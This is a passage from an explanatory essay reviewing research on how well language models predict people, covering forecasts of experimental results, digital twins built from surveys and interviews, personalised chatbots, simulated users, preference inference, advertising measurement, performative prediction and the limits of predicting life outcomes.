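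The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on papers released since May, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.1 means the average shifts by a tenth of the typical spread between people.

| Forecast, papers since May 2026 | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
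| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was 39% lower than that of a forecaster who always gave the average effect from the other papers. Part of the remaining error comes from the experiments, which measure effects imprecisely because they have a limited number of participants. When Vivalt subtracted this noise, for the questions where she could estimate it, Astra's error was 55% lower than that forecaster's. The old exaggeration was also mostly gone, since the reported effect was about 0.086 larger for each extra 0.1 in Astra's forecast.

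The models were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five models' ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and only GPT-5.1, at 65%, was clearly overconfident. When a model gave a wider range, its forecast also tended to be further off. These forecasts therefore pass the first two tests of a usable model, beating the average and stating uncertainty correctly. Inferences about individual personality mostly failed these tests.

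Leakage probably doesn't explain the results. No model reported recognising a result from the papers Vivalt kept, though some reported recognising results from papers she had already excluded because their findings had appeared earlier. The forecasts still beat the average when she dropped the papers each model had predicted best.

Selection is a bigger concern, because most of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt's models drafted from the plans had no clear match in the finished papers. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, and studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast. Vivalt did not compare the models with human forecasters on the same questions, so the results don't show that the models beat experts. Forecasts improved a lot between GPT-5.1 and the models after it, but the five newer models forecast about equally well, despite large differences in their other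 abilities.

### Experiments and chat logs

These results support the third step of the claim for people in general, but the models learned from ordinary text, not from conversations with users. Centaur also learned from controlled experiments, which contain information that chat logs usually lack.

An experiment records what each person did, while a chat log may show that someone was thinking of leaving her job but not whether she left. Experimenters also assign treatments at random, so a difference between the groups shows what the treatment caused. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user wrote, so a model trained on the logs can confuse cause and effect, as in the earlier example of discounts for customers who seemed about to leave. Training on more logs of the same kind would increase the model's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

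A company can close part of the gap by experimenting on its own users, as Cursor did when it gave different people different versions of Composer. If the company varies replies at random and records what people do next, its logs become experimental data, possibly on a larger scale than Psych-101. The logs might also cover situations missing from Psych-101, which concentrates on learning and decision-making and draws heavily on people from rich Western countries.

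A population model of this kind is useful even without information about individuals. A health service that has to send the same reminder to a million patients needs to know only which wording works best on average. But an accurate forecast of the average is little help in predicting how any one patient will respond. If a reminder raises some bell-curved measure of healthy behaviour by 0.1 standard deviations, a random patient who got the reminder will score higher than a random patient who didn't about 53% of the time.

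## How well models predict one particular person

Researchers test models of individuals mostly by building digital twins, which are language models that stand in for one particular person. They usually don't train the model. Instead, they put the person's survey answers or interview transcript into the prompt, tell the model to respond as that person, and ask it questions the person has also answered. The model isn't given the person's answers to these questions, so researchers can score its predictions against them.

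### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used a language model to simulate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, covering topics from the person's life story to their views on policing, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and the model received the person's whole transcript before answering each question.

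The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, and the twins were right 68.85% of the time. The participants also took the survey again two weeks later and repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get what they call normalised accuracy:

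68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85

The widely quoted result that twins reproduce people's answers 85% as accurately as people do themselves comes from dividing the twins' accuracy by people's consistency with their own earlier answers. The division allows for people's inconsistency, much as the noise ceiling does, but a perfect twin could score above 1. Someone who gives her usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer 10% of the time will agree with herself on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of repeats. A twin that always gave her usual answer would be right 90% of the time, so it would score 0.90/0.82, or about 1.1.

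A bigger problem is that a predictor with no information about anyone also gets a high normalised accuracy. In a later revision of the paper, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues reported how often guessing the most common answer to each question was right. The last two columns of the table follow from their accuracy figures.

| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap between the most common answer and the retest |
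|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 0.75, so 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds. But the interview closed half of the remaining gap, and adding survey answers closed two thirds of it. This is the best evidence so far that a language model with enough data can distinguish one person from another. It doesn't show whether the twins are calibrated, because their output is a single answer, not a probability.

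### Five people and three questions

A predictor can have a low average error and still have no information about individuals. In an invented example, five people answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | How important is your family to you? | How much do you enjoy parties? | How likely are you to change career this year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Chloe | 9 | 5 | 1 |
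| Dan | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Eva | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| **Average** | **8** | **5** | **2** |

Suppose the first twin predicts 8, 5 and 2 for everyone, with an average error of 0.8 points. Many studies define accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so this twin scores 92%. Its predictions also correlate with each person's three answers at 0.93 or more, because everyone rates family highly and a career change as unlikely. But it can't predict whether Ana or Ben would rather go to a party, because it predicts the same answers for both.

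The second twin predicts every answer exactly one point too high. It still puts the five people in the right order on every question, so its correlation across people is 1 for each question. Its accuracy is 90%, lower than the first twin's, but it would be more useful to someone deciding whom to invite to a party.

A correlation computed across questions for one person can therefore be high even if the predictor gives the same answers for everyone, whereas a correlation computed across people for one question is high only if the predictor distinguishes between people.

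### The funhouse mirrors

Much of the later research uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from Toubia and colleagues. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking and economic preferences. To test twins, researchers hold out 88 questions that the participants answered twice. Twins built from the other answers predicted the held-out answers with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which the participants' second answers matched their first.

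*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reconstructed that test and added the missing baseline, the average of the other participants' answers to each question. The baseline scored 75.6%, while the twins scored 72.7%.

Peng and colleagues invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics ranging from luxury goods to sharing misinformation. Each person's twin received all of that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters. The table's correlations are calculated across people for each outcome, then averaged.

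| What the predictor received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which could be chance. The correlation improved more clearly, to 0.197, but that accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Even if its guesses were pulled towards the average by the right amount, a model with this correlation would have a typical error only 2% smaller than if it guessed the average for everyone.

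Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, which they compare to the reflections in funhouse mirrors:

- **Insufficient individuation:** the twins' answers are too alike. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotyping:** the twins rely too much on demographics.
- **Representation bias:** the twins predict some groups, such as people with a particular level of education or income, better than others.
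- **Ideological bias:** their answers lean politically in ways that the real people's do not.
- **Hyper-rationality:** they make more rational choices than people do.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives extreme examples of hyper-rationality. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but the refusal rate among five models' twins was between 0.2% and 9.4%. A health service that tested a vaccination campaign on these twins would expect almost no resistance. Asked to estimate the number of African countries, one model's twins gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95% of the time, although many of the people they were meant to imitate would have got it wrong.

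The models' accuracy on the Twin-2K-500 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, close to the original result. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random predictions could produce. The correlations across questions for each person were much higher, as in the example of the five people.

### What twins miss about people

Weak correlations could mean that people are too inconsistent to predict. Ahn and colleagues tested this with the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500, which participants gave about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then split the variation in these differences into three parts.

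| Part | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| A stable tendency to answer higher or lower than others in general | 6.4% |
| Stable differences on particular questions | 54.8% |
| Noise, which changed between the two occasions | 38.8% |

Ana's answers in the invented example show why the second part matters so much. She is one point above average on family, one below on parties and average on changing career. These deviations cancel out, so she has no general tendency to answer high or low. She differs from the others only in how she answers particular questions.

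The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the stable differences on particular questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of those differences. So most of what the twins missed was predictable in principle, though predicting it might require the person's answer to nearly the same question.

The average answer predicted individuals better than the language model did in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison favors the average a little, because it was calculated from other people's answers to the same question. Nobody has those answers when a question is new, but a company with millions of users often has them for existing questions. In that case, a model of one person has to beat the average to be worth using.

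More personal data helped in Peng and colleagues' 19 studies. The model accounted for 0.1% of the variation in deviations with no personal data, 2.2% with demographics, and 4.4% with all the personal data. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1.

Part of the problem is that language models do not use all the information in the data. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the same personal records and to other participants' answers to each question. It accounted for 9.0% of the variation in the 19 studies, about twice as much as the language model, and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, where the language model accounted for 5.3%. The regression learned how each question related to the records, whereas the language model had to guess. This suggests that a company could build better models of individuals by combining each user's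 history with data on how thousands of others behaved.

When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers. But Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning more than halved how much the model captured of the stable differences between people on particular questions. Its predictions varied more, but the variation less often matched the right person.

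### When more data about a person helps

In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the twins recovered far more of the stable differences between people on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 questions about other things, although people's answers to the two sets contained similar amounts of stable information. One possible reason is that a persona can help only with questions related to what it records, and these personas included people's politics.

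The same explanation fits the best results from ordinary survey data. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They held out 183 questions and tested three open models, giving them 38 demographic facts about each person and increasing numbers of that person's other answers, up to 728.

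More data helped. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 had an accuracy of about 0.65 with no personal data, 0.706 with demographics, and 0.762 with all the personal data. The average correlation across people rose by 0.22, and the best single result was 0.59, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies. But the first quarter of the extra answers did not improve accuracy, and the last quarter barely changed the correlation.

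These twins were tested mostly on facts about people's lives, such as their jobs, housing, income and migration. Fewer than 4% of the held-out questions were about attitudes, values and personality. A twin whose data include someone's occupation and household size can estimate that person's income well without modeling their mind. Such estimates can still help a planner, but they are weak evidence that the model captures human psychology.

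The twins got similar help from Park and colleagues' interviews. The transcripts contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

But their revision also showed improvements in predicting personality. On a five-point scale, guessing the average Big Five scores for everyone was off by 0.65 on average. Twins given only demographics did no better, but those given interviews and survey answers were off by 0.47. People's own scores differed by 0.30 when they retook the test. This is a much clearer gain than models have achieved from Facebook posts or everyday conversation.

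The gain didn't carry over to choices with real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, guessing the average gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 for twins with demographics and 0.29 for twins with interviews and survey answers. Richer data roughly halved most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured but did not reduce hyper-rationality. People's descriptions of themselves may not reveal what they will do when generosity costs them money.

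### Better use of the same data

Several results suggest that the relevance of data matters more than the amount. Removing 80% of each interview lowered the accuracy of Park and colleagues' models only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Zhang and Ma found that digital twins predicted Big Five answers nearly as well from the most relevant part of a person's record as from the whole record. Both led to better predictions than demographics alone.

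Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tried to find the relevant part automatically. They used the pricing questions in Twin-2K-500, where a person sees a product and a price and says whether they would buy it. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the pricing questions and proposes traits that might affect the answers.
2. The system finds evidence of each trait in people's other answers and keeps only the traits that improve predictions.
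3. It learns a rule for when each remaining trait should make a purchase more or less likely.

Two of six proposed traits survived: restraint in spending and a preference for brands that few people buy. Together they drew on only seven survey questions. Deng and colleagues developed the method on 20 people and 20 products, then tested it on 30 other people and 20 other products.

Replacing the full survey history with these two traits and the rule raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% on participants' first set of answers, and from 55.8% to 62.6% on their repeated answers. Participants gave the same answer both times in 85.0% of cases. Larger models given the full history did not do significantly better than the small model with its seven questions.

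The baseline was the same model given the person's full history, which is a weak comparison because a coin toss would score 50%. The result shows that a model can use a person's history better than it normally does. The method would also have to beat each product's average to be shown usable.

In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) tested a more general way to organise a person's history. A language model rewrites the history as a three-part profile covering the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. In a test with 100 people and two small models, predictions from the profile were more accurate than predictions from the full history, by 1.27 percentage points with one model and 1.19 with the other.

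Most of the improvement came from the part of the profile about what people value, such as their budget and their attitude to risk. Letting the language model make bolder inferences when writing the profile produced no clear gain. The overall improvement also depends on how the tasks are weighted. The pricing questions were only one of 17 tasks but made up a third of the scored items. When Ye and colleagues weighted the tasks equally, the overall gain was statistically significant for only one of the two models.

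### Tuning a model to one person

These twins all answer surveys, but a chatbot has to choose replies that suit its user. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised chatbots on the people they were personalised for. In 2023, 1,500 people talked to various chatbots and rated their replies. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four models without being told which was which.

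The first was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama. The second was trained further on everyone's pooled ratings. The third was trained the same way but also learned ten "soft tokens" for each person. These are strings of numbers placed before the user's message that work somewhat like words, except that training can adjust them directly. The fourth had no extra training, but its prompt included the user's demographics and, for some users, a written summary of their preferences.

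| Model | Opening reply chosen as best | Rating compared with ordinary Llama, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings therefore came from learning what people like in general. Individual tuning added a statistically significant 1.5 points, but when people ranked the models after full conversations, the difference between the two tuned models could have been due to chance. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already adapt somewhat to individuals, because people with similar preferences may ask about similar things.

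Putting personal information in the prompt worked poorly, which is surprising because chatbot memory works in much the same way. Much of the poor result came from shorter replies, which users liked less. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and simple prompts, and expect the approach to work better in leading commercial systems.

### Simulated users

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o, now an old model, play each participant in the same experiment. It received the person's demographics, values and stated preferences for AI behaviour. The simulated users' overall ranking of the four models closely matched the real participants' ranking, and the models' estimated popularity in the two groups had a correlation of at least 0.98.

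Predictions for individuals were much worse. When GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it picked their favourite of the four models 40.1% of the time. When it held its own conversations, its accuracy fell to 32.3%, against 25% for random guessing. Always picking the individually tuned model might have done about as well, since that model's opening replies were people's favourites 31.8% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 68.8% of cases.

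Kirk and colleagues also compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.22 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.11 when it held its own conversations. Participants' ratings and rankings agreed with each other at 0.57.

One cause was GPT-4o's bias toward the model listed first, which was unrelated to personality. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. Real people showed only a slight preference for one position.

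The conversations differed too. Simulated users wrote polished messages, repeated details from their profiles and chose general policy debates over contentious subjects such as abortion. They were also much more likely to flatter the chatbot and agree with it. A flattering message from a real person tended to make the chatbot's next reply more flattering, but one from a simulated user tended to make it less flattering. A company that used these simulations to plan long conversations would therefore have wrongly predicted how both its users and its own chatbot would behave.

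## Limits that more data does not remove

Better models and longer records may fix some failures of digital twins. Others would remain even if a company kept every word its users typed, because the information it needs isn't in the record.

### One choice, several motives

Suppose a chatbot gives a user two answers to each question, one flattering and one blunt but more accurate, and she always picks the flattering one. A system can predict her next choice from very little data, but her choices don't reveal why she makes them.

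Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which gives a number for how much she wants each outcome, and a decision procedure *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her behaviour, π:

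*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure produces that behaviour from that reward, because one possible procedure ignores the reward and produces π whatever the person wants. The table gives four explanations of the user's choices.

| What she wants | How she decides | Her choice now | Her choice if each answer had an accuracy score |
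|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | She picks what she wants | Flattering | Flattering |
| Accuracy | She takes praise as a sign of accuracy | Flattering | Accurate |
| Bluntness | She always picks the opposite of what she wants | Flattering | Flattering |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the warmer answer out of habit | Flattering | Flattering |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. "She wants to do exactly what she does" takes hardly more code than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation takes more, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Reversing both what she wants and how she pursues it also turns any explanation into its opposite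 with almost no extra code. The third row follows from the first in this way, so choosing the simplest explanation can't even establish whether she loves flattery or hates it.

The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal arguments, for example that cultures differ over what counts as irrational. But the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not remove the limit. If the user switched to accurate answers once the answers came with scores, an observer could still claim that she wants praise and that the scores confused her.

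For many purposes this doesn't matter. A company that wants the user to renew her subscription can predict from her past choices that flattery will please her, and it doesn't need to know why. Her motive matters in two cases. One is a new situation, where there is no past behaviour to copy. If the company plans to add accuracy scores, for instance, she will react differently if the second row of the table is right than if one of the others is. The other case is when the goal is to benefit her. Flattery gives her what she wants if the first row is right, but misleads her if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

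People constantly judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest giving AI systems a minimal set of them. A language model has probably absorbed many already from what people write about one another, so it would rate the third row as absurd. It would have more trouble choosing between the first two rows, because both describe plenty of real people. Asking the user would help, but people miss some of their own biases, and their answers about what they value can change with the order of the questions.

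### What another message would have done

Logs don't show what effect a different message would have had, as in the earlier example of discounts for customers who seemed about to leave. Advertisers have the same problem. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016), in an early version of *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, illustrate it with an invented jewellery campaign. In their example, 0.02% of the people who never saw the adverts bought the jewellery, compared with 0.9% of those who saw them but didn't click. This difference isn't good evidence that the adverts worked, because the software that placed them had learned to show them to likely buyers. Almost everyone in the first group was a man, and most people in the second were women.

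The difference between two such groups has two parts:

difference in the logs = effect of the advert + difference that would have existed anyway

Here the difference in the logs is 0.88 percentage points. If 0.8% of the people who saw the adverts would have bought the jewellery anyway, the adverts added only 0.1 points, and the other 0.78 points come from existing differences between the people who saw them and the people who didn't. Data on a million more customers would make the 0.88 figure more precise but would not show how much of it the adverts caused.

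Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) used 15 experiments at Facebook, with 500 million user observations. Each experiment withheld a campaign's adverts from a random group, so the researchers knew the adverts' true effect, apart from sampling error. They then tried to recover that effect from ordinary logs, adjusting for extensive data on users' demographics and behaviour, and often failed. According to a 2023 version by Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three in half of the studies, whichever method they used.

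*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a larger study, did no better with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely the user was to respond. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which adverts increased each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Logs, newer method | Logs, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
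| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The newer method uses machine learning to adjust for differences between users who saw the adverts and users who didn't, but it still estimated the effect on final steps at almost five times its true size. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook chooses each advert in an instant auction, and platforms typically don't store all the details that determined who saw which advert.

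A chatbot company is better placed in this respect. Its chatbot's replies depend on text that the company can store, and chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two users who wrote the same thing may get different replies by chance. This gives the company a small experiment. But most of the random variation is in wording. If the chatbot always responds to a certain kind of distress by suggesting a break, the company can't learn from its logs what would have happened without that suggestion.

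Experiments like Cursor's can show this for users in general, provided there are enough of them. Suppose 1% of people buy a product without a message and 1.05% buy it with one, a relative increase of 5%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 630,000 people in each group, by a standard rule of thumb. The largest chatbots have that many users, but no single user can be in both groups at once. A chatbot can learn what works for one person by randomising something that recurs, such as whether her reminders arrive in the morning or the evening. It can't do this with a decision she makes once, such as whether to leave her husband.

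### Predictions that change what they predict

An experiment measures how people respond to a message, but people can also respond to a prediction about them. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default on a loan. The bank charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

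A hypothetical language-learning app predicts how many minutes a day its users will practise and shows them the figure as a target. If the prediction is θ, they practise for an average of 10 + *e*θ minutes a day, where *e* measures how strongly they respond to the target. The company regularly retrains the app on the latest data, so each new prediction is the average practice time that followed the previous one. The table starts from a prediction of 0.

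| Retraining rounds | Prediction if *e* = 0.5 | Prediction if *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

When *e* is 0.5, each round halves the prediction's distance from 20. The process settles at 20 because users who see that prediction practise for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. Retraining there produces the same model, and its predictions are correct for the behaviour they cause. When *e* is 1.2, every increase in the prediction raises practice by a larger amount, so the predictions grow without limit.

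Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that outcomes can shift when the model changes by one unit. The company minimises a measure of error, where γ is a lower limit on how sharply that measure curves and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. For squared error in this example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the app, ε is the absolute value of *e*. When ε is 1.2, the predictions diverge even if the company collects data from a billion users. Retraining every five hours, as Cursor does, would make them diverge faster.

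Real users would have a limit. If nobody will practise for more than 60 minutes, the predictions rise to 60 and stay there. The app then predicts the average exactly, but users practise for an hour because it told them they would. A company that checks only the accuracy of its forecasts might think it had discovered how much people like to practise.

Some people do the opposite of what others expect. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, because making any prediction causes an outcome that differs from it.

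Even a stable model need not be the most accurate one. In another of their examples, stronger predictions make people easier to predict. Suppose 70% of one group of users would accept a suggestion if the system gave no hint of what it expected, and acceptance rises by 2 points for every 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50%. In a second group, 30% would accept without a hint, and acceptance falls by 2 points for every 10 points by which the prediction is below 50%. The stable prediction for the first group is 75%, because 75% accept when the system predicts that figure, and its Brier score is 0.188. If the system predicts 83% instead, only about 77% accept, but the Brier score improves to 0.183 because the users have become more uniform. A developer who searches for the model with the best score in use would therefore choose one that exaggerates and pushes people towards what it predicts,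 much as a recommender can change its users' preferences.

The effect is small here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the best model.

The best reply is that users often respond only weakly to predictions. A private estimate that only slightly changes the chatbot's tone probably has an *e* close to zero, and retraining will then settle quickly near the best model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) also proves that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in more cases. For example, if *e* is −1.2, so that users practise less the more the app expects of them, ordinary retraining produces predictions that swing ever more widely between high and low. Training on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds makes them settle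 at about 4.5 minutes. Averaging doesn't help when *e* is +1.2, because the errors don't alternate and so can't cancel out. A company could instead estimate *e* directly by showing different targets to different users, and then take it into account.

### Lives that surprised every team

These three limits concern how behaviour is interpreted or influenced, but some events may be hard to predict even for an observer who only watches. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, visited the families' homes and given the children psychological tests. This produced 12,942 variables on 4,242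 families, covering birth to age nine.

The organisers gave researchers these records and, for half of the families, six outcomes from when the child was 15. These included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Researchers then had to predict the outcomes for the other families. In total, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, using whatever methods they liked. Salganik and colleagues scored them on families they had held back:

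*R*² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from guessing the average)

A model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which means the best models' typical errors were about 11% and 2.5% smaller, respectively, than those from guessing the average. A simple model with only four variables did nearly as well. Three described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

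The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. All the teams mispredicted the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes. The models' errors were small for families who weren't evicted and large for those who were, the families that anyone hoping to help would most need to identify.

With half of the outcomes held back, though, the teams had only about 2,000 families to learn from. A later challenge in the Netherlands had far more data. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The two datasets were a detailed survey and official records on about 6 million people, including their income, housing, family and social networks. Teams trained on about 4 million of the people in the records.

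The best model based on the survey identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of those it picked did have one. The best model based on official records identified 64%, but only 55% of those it picked had a child. These results look better than the ones for American families, but the two challenges can't be compared directly because they used different scores and outcomes. In the official records, adding people beyond about 100,000 barely improved performance. A language model trained on written versions of people's life histories did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees.

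The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model using only their answers scored 0.64 on F1, a measure that combines the two percentages above, compared with 0.76 for the best model overall. This suggests that a single relevant statement can be more useful for prediction than decades of official records, which is encouraging for chatbots because users often mention their plans.

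Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error is due to chance. They simulated couples who all knew whether they wanted a child and acted on it, leaving conception, miscarriage and failed contraception to chance. A model that knew each couple's intention would still score only between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey's scale, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored well below that, so better information could still help. Adding predictions from the official records to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who had both survey data and records.

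Other outcomes are easier to predict from text. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Both outcomes reflect abilities and habits that last for years and affect how a person writes, whereas an eviction may depend on a landlord the person hasn't met yet. Predicting how a user will respond to a chatbot's next message is also much easier than predicting her life six years ahead.

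### What changes and what users leave out

Perdomo and colleagues assume that people will behave the same way whenever the same model is deployed. But people also change for reasons unrelated to any prediction, and old conversations then describe them less accurately.

Suppose a chatbot estimates a user's anxiety on a scale from 0 to 100, and each month's conversations give an independent estimate with a typical error of 10 points. If her anxiety never changed, averaging a hundred months would reduce the error to 1 point. If it drifts up or down by a typical 3 points a month, the error never falls below about 5 points, however many months of conversations the chatbot has and however well it weights old and new estimates. More informative conversations each month would lower that limit, because they would reduce the error before her anxiety had time to change much.

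Users also choose what to tell a chatbot and when. Suppose this user is anxious on 20% of evenings, and writes to the chatbot on 80% of her anxious evenings but only 10% of the others. She then writes while anxious on 16% of all evenings (0.2 × 0.8) and while not anxious on 8% (0.8 × 0.1), so two thirds of her conversations take place on anxious evenings. As she writes more, the chatbot's estimate of how often she is anxious settles more firmly at 67%, instead of 20%. Correcting it requires knowing how often she writes on each kind of evening, which the conversations can't show because they leave out the evenings when she doesn't write. Asking her how she is on randomly chosen days would help, if she answered, and so might data from her calendar or email.

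The Dutch challenge shows how a selective sample can mislead. The survey had 6,877 eligible members, but researchers could tell from it whether someone had gone on to have a child in only 1,382 cases, and in 22% of those the person had. When the researchers used official records to fill in missing outcomes in the training data, the share who had a child fell to 15% in that data, and the best model's F1 score dropped from 0.76 to 0.68. They could check this because the Dutch state records every birth, but a chatbot company rarely has a comparable record of what its users do outside their conversations.

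## How a model of people is used in planning

A model of people with all of these limits can still help a planner pick a better action than it would have picked without the model. The planner can do this without explaining what someone does or predicting the next six years of her life.

### The decision rule

The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value. Because the planner is unsure what the person is like, it averages over the possibilities:

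expected value of an action = sum, over all types of person, of (probability that the person is this type × value of the action for this type)

Suppose a health service can send one of two messages encouraging people to book a check-up. Its patients are of two equally common types, and the table shows how often each message succeeds.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
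| Message B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.425 |

Without a user model, the service does best by sending message A to everyone, which succeeds 45% of the time. A model that correctly identified everyone's type would let it send A to the first type and B to the second, which would succeed 55% of the time. A user model can therefore raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

A realistic model adds less. Suppose a classifier identifies either type correctly 70% of the time. When it labels a patient type 1, message A's expected success rate is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51, and B's is 0.395. When it labels her type 2, A's is 0.39 and B's is 0.455. The service therefore sends A in the first case and B in the second, and its average success rate is 0.4825. The classifier provides only about a third of the possible gain.

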